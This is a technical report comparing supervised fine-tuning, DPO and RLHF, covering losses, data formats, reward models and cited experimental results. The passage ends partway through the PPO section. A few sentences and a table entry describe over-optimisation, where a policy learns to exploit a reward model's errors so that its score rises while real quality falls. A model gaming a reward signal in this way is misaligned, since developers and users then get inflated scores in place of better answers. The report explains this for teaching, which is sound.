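# SFT, DPO and RLHF compared: inputs, update rules and resulting behaviour

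## The three methods in one table

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are post-training methods. They turn a pretrained language model, which continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. In SFT, developers train the model on written answers. In DPO, they train it on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled. In RLHF, they use such pairs to train a second network that scores answers, and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well.

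*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied SFT and then RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO to pursue the same goal as RLHF without reinforcement learning.

### How a model assigns probability to an answer

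A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose a model is given the prompt "What color is the sky?" In this invented example, it assigns "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of the answer, then "is" 0.8, "blue" 0.4 and the full stop 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer, "It is blue.", is the product of these, 0.144. If "green" has a probability of 0.02 in place of "blue" and the other probabilities stay the same, the probability of "It is green." is 0.0072, a twentieth as much.

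Training code works with logarithms of these probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, y₁, y₂ and so on its tokens, and π the probability under the model. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which for "It is blue." is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.92 − 0.11 = −1.94. The methods use logarithms partly because the probability of a long answer can be too small to store. An answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which a 32-bit number rounds to zero, while its log-probability is about −347. The sum also has one term per token, so training can work on each token separately. But each further token adds a term of zero or less, so a long answer usually has a lower total than a short one, whatever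 its quality. DPO and the penalty in RLHF instead use the answer's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under an earlier copy.

The model's parameters, billions of numerical weights, determine all these probabilities. Training uses a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the developer wants on the current examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. A gradient step changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. SFT, DPO and RLHF all consist of many such steps, but they differ in the loss and the text used to compute it.

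Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, a training step that makes "blue" more likely must make some other token less likely. All prompts also share the same parameters, so a step on a question about the sky also shifts the answers to questions about the sea. This sharing lets a model follow instructions it never saw in training, but it also means that training on one task can damage performance on another. Ouyang and colleagues saw both effects. InstructGPT could answer questions about code, which was very rare in its fine-tuning data, but during RLHF it got worse relative to GPT-3 on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

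### Why a next-token predictor needs more training

Pretraining runs this procedure over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, with a loss that measures how badly the model predicts each next token. The result is a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the output of a base model with that of a post-trained one. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling act and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, and stopped.

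Both models had the fact. A web page containing those words may well continue with many other facts, so the base model's text is a reasonable prediction but a poor answer. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Rafailov and colleagues give the sharper example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good predictor of human text has to account for it, but nobody wants an assistant that asserts it half the time.

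Size alone did not fix this for GPT-3. Ouyang's labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The extra training also took little computing. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) lists 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the largest InstructGPT and 60 for its reinforcement-learning stage, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The two stages together took under 2% as much computing as pretraining, leaving out the cost of the human labels. The share has grown since, mostly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

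### Terms the methods share

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to probabilities over actions. Lambert's *Training Overview* applies the term to language models by treating the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action that earns one reward. The policy is therefore the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The term is also useful for SFT and DPO because it distinguishes the model being trained from any frozen models used alongside it.

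The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood when the stage began, normally the SFT model. DPO and RLHF both discourage the policy from drifting away from it. RLHF does so with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's. Beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β holds the policy closer. DPO has the same β inside its loss. RLHF needs this constraint, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, because its scoring network is accurate only on text like the text it trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

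A demonstration is a prompt with one response that the model should imitate. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label is relative, so both responses may be good or both bad. People also disagree about which response is better; the labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers often build it from the SFT model, replacing the final layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs the score, and train it on preference pairs until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones.

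Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model as it currently stands in training, and off-policy if they come from people, other models or earlier versions. In the standard DPO procedure, developers sample both responses of each pair from the SFT model, so the data are on-policy at the first gradient step. The policy then changes while the pairs stay fixed, so the data become slightly more off-policy with every step. When Lambert describes the preference data of Tülu 3 as on-policy, he must be using the term in a looser sense that allows for this drift.

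### One prompt, three kinds of record

*Dataset formats and types*, a guide to Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, uses a question about the sky to show how the records differ.

| Training run | Prompt | Answer in the record |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | What color is the sky? | It is blue. |
| DPO | What color is the sky? | Chosen: It is blue. Rejected: It is green. |
| RLHF, training the reward model | What color is the sky? | Chosen: It is blue. Rejected: It is green. |
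| RLHF, reinforcement learning | What color is the sky? | None; the policy writes its own |

RLHF needs preference pairs for the reward model and a separate set of prompts without answers. In TRL, the DPO trainer and the reward-model trainer take preference pairs, while the main reinforcement-learning trainers take prompts alone.

Removing the rejected answer from a preference pair leaves a demonstration, and removing both answers leaves a prompt. A team with preference pairs can therefore assemble the records for any of the three methods, although a chosen answer is only the better of two and may make a mediocre demonstration. A demonstration can't be converted into a preference pair because it contains no worse answer, so a team with only demonstrations can run SFT but must collect comparisons before it can run DPO or RLHF.

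The sky example is easier than real data in one respect, since its rejected answer is false. Many real pairs differ in manner. OpenAI recommends DPO for getting the tone of a chat message right, or for making a summary focus on the right things, where neither answer need contain an error. (The advice may outlast the product: OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and takes no new users.)

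For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 prompts with ranked responses and 31,000 prompts without answers. For *WildTrace*, a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained an open base model with 7 billion parameters using SFT on 2.15 million demonstrations, DPO on 260,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. They used about 165 times as many demonstrations as for InstructGPT, but the increase in comparisons was much smaller. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, so the 33,000 prompts yielded at least roughly 200,000 pairs. Two runs are too few to show a trend, but sizes of preference datasets are hard to interpret without knowing whether they count prompts or pairs.

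### The summary table

| Method | One training record | Who wrote the text trained on | The update | Models in memory | Left at the end | Behaviour it tends to produce | Commonest failure | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompt and one answer | People or another model | Raise the probability of each token of the answer | 1: policy | A model | Tends to answer in the format and style of the demonstrations | Copies flaws in the demonstrations; errors compound once an answer strays from them | First |
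| DPO | Prompt, chosen answer, rejected answer | Usually the SFT model or other models, before training | Widen the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, relative to the reference model | 2: policy, reference model | A model | Tends to move tone and style towards the chosen answers | Likelihood displacement: the chosen answer itself becomes less probable | After SFT |
| RLHF | Reward model: as for DPO. Reinforcement learning: prompt only | The policy, during training | Make sampled answers likelier if they score better than expected, and less likely if worse | 4 with PPO: policy, reference model, reward model, value network | A model and a reward model | Tends towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including on prompts nobody labelled | Over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls | After SFT |

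Each row describes one method from data to result, and each column compares the methods. The RLHF row covers two training runs. Its entries for authorship, update and memory describe the second run, reinforcement learning, which needs more resources than the first.

SFT normally comes first, whether DPO or RLHF follows. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy already produces occasionally, and a base model seldom produces a tidy answer to a question, so Lambert treats a strong starting point as a condition for RLHF. DPO also needs one. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model to use as the reference, they first trained one on the chosen answers, which is itself SFT. DPO and RLHF are alternatives for the next stage, though some developers run DPO and then reinforcement learning.

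The authorship column probably explains the most. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its main distinction on authorship. SFT trains on responses supplied by experts, while reinforcement learning updates the model from its own generations. A model trained only on others' good answers has never had to continue from its own mistakes. When it makes one in use, it is in a position the demonstrations do not cover, so further mistakes become more likely and errors accumulate. Reinforcement learning puts the policy in those positions during training and scores what it does there. DPO falls between the two because its text often comes from a model closely related to the policy but stays fixed once training begins.

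Lambert describes SFT as updating the model per token, and RLHF as tuning whole responses and including negative feedback, or examples of what to avoid. DPO also includes negative feedback, through the rejected answer. SFT has no equivalent, because a demonstration raises the probability of one answer without specifying which other answers should become less likely.

The memory column gives the number of networks, but networks differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model. A frozen network also needs less memory than one being trained, because it needs no gradients. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm of the original RLHF systems, uses four networks and trains two of them, the policy and a value network that estimates how well a response is likely to score. GRPO (group relative policy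 optimization), a common replacement, compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value network, so it needs only three networks.

RLHF's reward model can be reused after training. A developer can have it score new candidate answers and keep only the best for another round of SFT. DPO produces no separate reward model, though the subtitle of the DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". A developer who has kept the reference model can use how far DPO has raised an answer's probability above the reference model's as an implicit score.

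The behaviour and failure columns need the most caution because they describe tendencies, which the training data can override. For example, a model trained with SFT on answers sampled from an RLHF-trained assistant will pick up much of that assistant's manner. The failure listed as most common for each method is a judgement about which fault best characterises it, since nobody has counted failed training runs.

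### Same label, different use

DPO and RLHF start from the same kind of label. A person, or a model used in their place, compares two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. A developer could use the same file of labeled pairs for both methods.

RLHF uses the preference pairs to train a reward model, and the policy never trains on them directly. The policy writes new answers to other prompts, the reward model scores them, and the scores drive the update. RLHF can therefore use a limited set of human judgements to score any number of new answers, but the reward model only approximates human judgement, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. DPO uses each label only to update the policy on the two answers in that pair. It has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also adds no new answers to training, so it gets no direct signal about answers outside the pairs.

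RLHF and DPO formally have the same goal, which is to maximize reward minus β times the distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about how preferences arise from underlying scores, fitting the preference pairs directly can find the policy that is best for RLHF. This result is about the optimum and doesn't establish whether actual RLHF and DPO training runs, with finite data and imperfect networks, reach the same policy.

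### Two uses of the word "RLHF"

This shared goal is one reason the term "RLHF" causes confusion in the literature. In its narrow sense, RLHF means training a reward model on human preferences, then optimising the policy against it with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues use the term this way, as do Rafailov and colleagues when they contrast DPO with "PPO-based RLHF". In its wide sense, RLHF covers any training on preferences, including DPO. Rafailov and colleagues' abstract comes close to this sense when it presents DPO as a solution to "the standard RLHF problem", since a problem can have solutions that don't use reinforcement learning.

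Lambert remarks that "RLHF" has colloquially come to cover several overlapping approaches, and he uses the term in both a narrow and a wide sense. His three-step account of RLHF has a reward model and a reinforcement-learning optimiser. He also says RLHF plays a major role in the Tülu 3 recipe, whose stages he lists as instruction tuning, training on about a million preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The only reinforcement learning in that list does not use human preferences, so the recipe includes RLHF only in the wide sense, through its preference-training stage.

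The table and the rest of this report use "RLHF" in the narrow sense. When a developer says a model "was trained with RLHF", it is often unclear which sense they mean. The training was RLHF in the narrow sense if the policy generated new answers during training and a separate reward model scored them. If the developer trained the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, the method was DPO or one of its variants, even if the developer called it RLHF.

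## Supervised fine-tuning: learning from written answers

SFT keeps the next-token loss of pretraining but applies it only to the answers in the demonstrations.

### From prompt to training example

Developers start by collecting prompts. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert advises choosing prompts that resemble the requests the finished model will get. He describes teams mixing existing datasets and watching how benchmark scores change, while also writing new examples for skills where the model lags.

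Each prompt then needs an answer. People can write it, as the labellers did for InstructGPT, or a stronger model can. Usually, a model produces variations on a set of prompts, often human-written ones, and a strong model answers them all. Lambert says this easily gives ten times as much data. The model in training can also supply its own answers, provided they are filtered. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a base model generate four answers to each of 100,000 maths questions and kept the ones that a checking program marked correct, about 140,000 in total. Fine-tuning on samples selected this way is called rejection sampling.

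A chat template turns each conversation into a single string of tokens, with markers showing where the system message (standing instructions, such as a persona), the user's message and the assistant's answer begin and end. Model families use different markers, and Lambert warns that a small mismatch with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can break training. The software stops generating when the model produces the marker that closes the answer. The base Llama model that ran on from George W. Bush to the calendar for 2009 had not learned to end its answer with this marker.

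Next, the training code masks the prompt. The model reads the system and user tokens, but they add nothing to the loss, so it learns to answer requests rather than write them. In conversations with several turns, developers train either on every assistant turn or on only the last one. Training on every turn gives the model more answers to learn from, but it also teaches the model to imitate any poor answers in the earlier turns.

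The optimiser then lowers the loss in small steps. Lambert's example uses batches of 256 sequences, compared with 1,024 to 2,048 in pretraining. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining. The lower rate helps to prevent the model from overfitting (memorising) the fine-tuning dataset, which is much narrower than the web.

### The loss and its gradient

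The SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, also called cross-entropy:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and y₍<t₎ for the answer's tokens before position t. Those tokens always come from the demonstration, even where the model would have written something else.

At each position the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. For every other token, the gradient is that token's own probability. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

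Suppose the prompt is again "What color is the sky?", but the demonstration reads "It is grey." Leaving out the closing marker, the answer has four tokens:

| Token | Probability p | Loss, −log p | Upward push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| grey | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total loss is 2.41, and the mean loss per token is 0.60. Training code commonly uses the mean so that the loss does not depend on the answer's length.

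"Grey" gets the largest push because it was the least likely token. At the same position, "blue" has a probability of 0.4, so its logit gets a downward push of 0.40, and the remaining tokens share the other 0.35. "Blue" is also a good answer to the question, but it gets the largest downward push because it was the most likely alternative.

### Choosing the examples

In 2023, the LIMA project fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen and varied examples. Jiang and colleagues describe the model's alignment as comparable to that of much larger models, and LIMA became a standard argument for quality over quantity. Datasets in open recipes have since grown. According to Lambert, a model trained on about 10,000 human-written examples could match the state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared. He now says about a million prompts are enough to train an excellent starting model for RLHF,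 with diminishing returns beyond that. The demonstrations have also become longer because many now include pages of reasoning.

Lambert still holds that quality matters more than quantity, and that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough in a single domain. The two figures are compatible if the examples serve different purposes. A few examples can teach a format or draw out a skill the base model mostly has, but a general assistant needs examples of many skills.

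A training example's quality is also hard to judge from the example alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, sorted datasets into easy, medium and hard thirds by the length of the worked solutions, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on each third. With one maths dataset, the medium third gave the best test score, 68.3%, against 61.1% for the easy third and 61.7% for the hard third. With another, the easy third gave the best score.

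The amount of data explained much of the disagreement. Removing the longest tenth of the solutions helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with generated arithmetic problems, whose difficulty they could set exactly. Models trained on easy problems improved on easy tests and got worse on hard ones. Models trained on too few very hard problems got worse at every level, although they had fitted their training data. These results come from small models and mostly from mathematics, but they suggest that a team with little data should avoid filling its training set with the hardest examples. Selecting answers by reward score can also make a model worse. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a 2026 comparison of four sets of answers to identical maths problems, found that high-reward data could impair the reasoning of small models.

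Models now write most SFT answers. Lambert says that human data are still necessary for novel tasks, and gives specialist work in healthcare and law as current examples. Models are used partly because they cost less, but their answers may also be easier to learn from. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that model-written answers suit SFT better than human ones, partly because the base model already assigns them higher probability. The gradient above is smaller for likelier tokens, so training on these answers changes the model less.

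Experiments by Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model averaged 15.9% on five maths benchmarks before training. SFT on 100,000 solutions from a public dataset, NuminaMath-CoT, raised this to 18.0%, while SFT on the model's own verified answers raised it to 24.0%. The second set was also larger, and a program had checked every answer in it, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole difference. Training only on a model's own correct answers also excludes any question it never answers correctly. Answers from another model can cover those questions, but they carry over that model's errors and mannerisms.

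Developers must also choose the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset. With each pass, the model fits the demonstrations more closely, and after enough passes it starts to memorise them. Developers usually guard against this with early stopping, which means testing the model on held-out examples during training and keeping the version that does best. Wu and colleagues used one epoch for their coding experiments, and Liu and colleagues used three for generated arithmetic.

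### How imitation goes wrong

The loss treats every token in a demonstration as correct. If a factual error or a verbal tic had appeared in place of "grey" and had the same probability, it would have received the same push of 0.75. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that an unlikely token may be valuable new information or noise, and that SFT makes its strongest corrections where the two are hardest to tell apart. A model trained this way can repeat the mistakes and stock phrases in its demonstrations.

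The fault can also make a model lose skill. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, SFT lowered a 7-billion-parameter maths model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition, from 6.7% to 2.5%, although its average over five benchmarks rose. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, attribute most of the damage from ordinary SFT to the tenth of the tokens that the base model rated least probable. In support, they found that a maths model trained on only the most probable tenth did better than one trained on all the tokens.

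Because demonstrations include no negative feedback, SFT lowers the alternatives to a demonstrated token according to how likely they are, regardless of whether they are right or wrong. This is why "blue" lost more than "green" would have. A developer who notices a particular bad answer can't use SFT to train against it directly, and can only add demonstrations of good answers and hope that they displace it.

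Errors also compound once an answer strays from the demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues note that SFT shares this weakness with behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each token. If it always recovers immediately, a 500-token answer contains 0.5 wrong tokens on average. If it never recovers, so that every token after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 107 wrong tokens in a 500-token answer and about 368 in a 1,000-token answer.

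Real models fall between these extremes, because pretraining text includes people correcting themselves. The problem appears as long answers that begin well and then drift. The loss on held-out demonstrations can fail to show it at all, because the model predicts each token from the demonstration's own text, as it does in training. Developers therefore need to test the answers that the model generates.

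### Facts the model does not know

A demonstration may contain a fact that the base model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect of such demonstrations on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each short factual question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

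The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it answered fewer test questions correctly. A linear fit to the results gives the test accuracy in per cent as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. The fit accounts for 86% of the variation.

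How much this matters depends on the length of training. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% with early stopping, which came after 5 to 10 epochs, and 25.8% after 50 epochs. Over the same period, its accuracy on questions that the base model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Filtering out the unknown examples made almost no difference with early stopping, because the model had learned few of them by then, but it helped greatly at 50 epochs. The best single category to train on was facts that the base model got right only some of the time, which gave 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right.

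Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues later reproduced the finding on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), though one of the original researchers was on the team. In their main test, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy held steady. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies that found more hallucination in long-form answers and after training on instruction data.

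The damage was smaller with ordinary data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it had started.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. One is to train only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. In the controlled test, this kept accuracy on known facts at 93%, but the model learned almost none of the new ones, so it suits developers who don't need them. The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. The model first learns the question format from known facts, and a frozen copy of it becomes the teacher. Further training then penalizes the model when its token probabilities move away from the teacher's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without self-distillation, and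 accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

The cause is less settled. A common explanation is that SFT trains the model to answer every question, whether or not it has the knowledge, and so teaches it to guess. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others named with random strings of characters. If guessing were the cause, both groups should cause similar errors. But learning about the places with realistic names caused errors about real cities such as Milan, while learning about those named with random strings caused almost none, even with a million new facts. This suggests that new facts interfere with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way.

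However, that experiment concerns facts that the model had learned and then lost. Guessing may still explain wrong answers about facts it never learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in the unfamiliar examples from their training data.

### Reweighting the loss

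Several groups have tried to repair SFT by changing how much each token counts. The best-known attempt is dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which Wu and colleagues proposed after analysing SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives that token:

L(θ) = −Σₜ sg[pₜ] log pₜ

pₜ is the probability of the demonstrated token at position t, and sg ("stop gradient") means the training code treats the multiplier as a constant. The push on the demonstrated token's logit changes from 1 − pₜ to pₜ(1 − pₜ). For "It is grey.", the four pushes become 0.25, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.09, so the largest now goes to "It" instead of "grey". Demonstrated tokens with very low probability under the model get almost no push.

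Li, Qiu and colleagues tested a loss with the same gradient on a wider range of tasks. The table sets their results beside those of Wu and colleagues, as percentages:

| Task | Tested by | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Wu and colleagues | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Li, Qiu and colleagues | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | Wu and colleagues | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
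| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | Li, Qiu and colleagues | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Li, Qiu and colleagues | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Factual questions | Wu and colleagues | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 |
| Word puzzles in typed characters, Qwen2.5-7B | Li, Qiu and colleagues | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The gains in maths replicated closely, and both groups found that DFT beat SFT at coding. But on the medical questions, factual questions and puzzles, DFT was either not clearly better than SFT or much worse. Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how well pretraining had prepared the model for each task. Before fine-tuning, the average probability of a demonstrated token was 0.81 for a Qwen maths model on maths, about 0.5 on medical questions and about 0.01 on the puzzles. At a probability of 0.01, DFT's update is a hundredth the size of SFT's, so the model can barely learn. In maths,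 an improbable token is more often noise, and dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as DFT. A developer can measure these probabilities before training and keep the ordinary SFT loss where they are low.

DFT also narrows the range of answers. Suppose 60% of demonstrators call the sky blue and 40% call it grey. With enough training, SFT gets the model to give both answers in those proportions. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common token, in this case "blue". That does little harm when a problem has one right answer, but it is a drawback in open-ended writing. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a KL penalty to DFT, which Liu and colleagues describe as a way to limit the model's drift from the original.

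Weighting of this kind can't supply the missing negative signal. As Li, He and colleagues note, a weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge the push towards a demonstrated token but can't reverse it. Their method, SCALE, runs ordinary SFT and freezes the result. It then learns where to strengthen, weaken or reverse the changes SFT made, favouring settings that make the model's predictions more confident. In the developers' own maths tests on three small Qwen models, SCALE beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points. However, relying on confidence is risky when a model is confidently wrong.

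## RLHF: learning a reward from comparisons, then optimising it

RLHF adds the negative feedback that SFT lacks. The first of its two stages trains the reward model, starting from a set of comparisons.

### Collecting the comparisons

Developers sample several answers to each prompt, usually from the SFT model, and a judge compares them. For InstructGPT, labellers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. Most of the answers came from SFT models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

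A ranking has to be split into pairs before a reward model can train on it. If a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, the ranking yields six preference pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. They also found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs, up to eight in a ranking of nine. To fix this, they put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. The model then processes each answer only once, which also saves computation.

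### Fitting the reward model

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ is the chosen answer's score, r₂ the rejected answer's, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

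loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.8 and the rejected answer 0.6. The difference is 1.2, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. The update raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, each with a gradient of magnitude 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.46 and the gradient magnitude 0.77, so training concentrates on the pairs the reward model gets wrong.

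The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same loss as 1.8 and 0.6. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also never compares answers to different prompts, so scores of 1.8 on one prompt and 0.6 on another are weak evidence about which answer is better.

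The formula also does not distinguish close choices from strong disagreement among labellers. If 70% of them prefer one answer, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.85, whether everyone found the choice close or 70% felt strongly one way and 30% strongly the other.

Labeller disagreement also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose comparisons they had trained on, about the same rate at which those labellers agreed with one another. They predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers outside the training group.

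### Human and AI judges

Because human comparisons are expensive, Ouyang's team had most of them labelled by only one contractor each, so a mistaken or eccentric choice usually went into training unchecked. During training, the researchers also told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed that order for the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one they later applied.

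In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model or an existing reward model replaces the human labeller. It produces labels quickly and applies the same standard every time. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) obtained 100,000 comparisons this way because measuring overoptimization with human labels would have cost too much.

Consistency is a drawback when an AI judge is biased. Random errors by many people partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a fixed bias in an AI judge, such as a preference for confident wording, pushes every label the same way, and the new reward model learns that bias. Where answers have a checkable result, a program can compare them instead. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on an open maths model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model whose training labels came from checking whether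 answers were correct.

### The objective and the KL penalty

In the second stage, training maximises the average score of the policy's answers minus the KL penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over the training prompts x and the policy's own answers y, and π_ref is the reference model. (This objective has an exact solution, which DPO exploits.) In InstructGPT's version, the code estimates the KL term from each sampled answer and subtracts it from the score:

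R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The bracket is the log-ratio. Suppose an answer scores 1.8, its log-ratio is 10 and β is 0.05. The penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which leaves a reward of 1.3. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty would be 0.2. A log-ratio of 10 means that the policy makes the answer about 22,000 times as probable as the reference model does. A 500-token answer reaches that ratio if each token is only about 2% more probable.

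If the policy has made an answer less likely, that answer's log-ratio is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus. But the log-ratio can't be negative when averaged over all the answers the policy might write.

### From rewards to advantages

PPO trains a value network to predict the reward, because the same reward can be high for one prompt and low for another. The advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. If an answer earns 1.3 and the prediction was 0.9, the advantage is +0.4, and the update makes the answer's tokens more likely. If the prediction was 2, the advantage is −0.7, and the update makes them less likely.

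The reward model scores only the finished answer, but the value network predicts the reward still to come after every token, which helps to identify which tokens made the answer better or worse. If the prediction for an answer to "What color is the sky?" is 0.9 after "It is" and falls to 0.3 after "green", the drop of 0.6 counts against "green". PPO commonly uses generalized advantage estimation, which combines each of these one-step changes with what happens later in the answer. Training the value network reduces the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

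Standard reinforcement learning also discounts later rewards. Lambert explains that RLHF usually omits this discount so that the algorithm treats all the tokens as parts of one action.

### The clipped update

Generating answers is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the version that wrote the answers, and the advantages become less reliable with every further step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps on the same data often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy limits how much each token's probability can profitably change:

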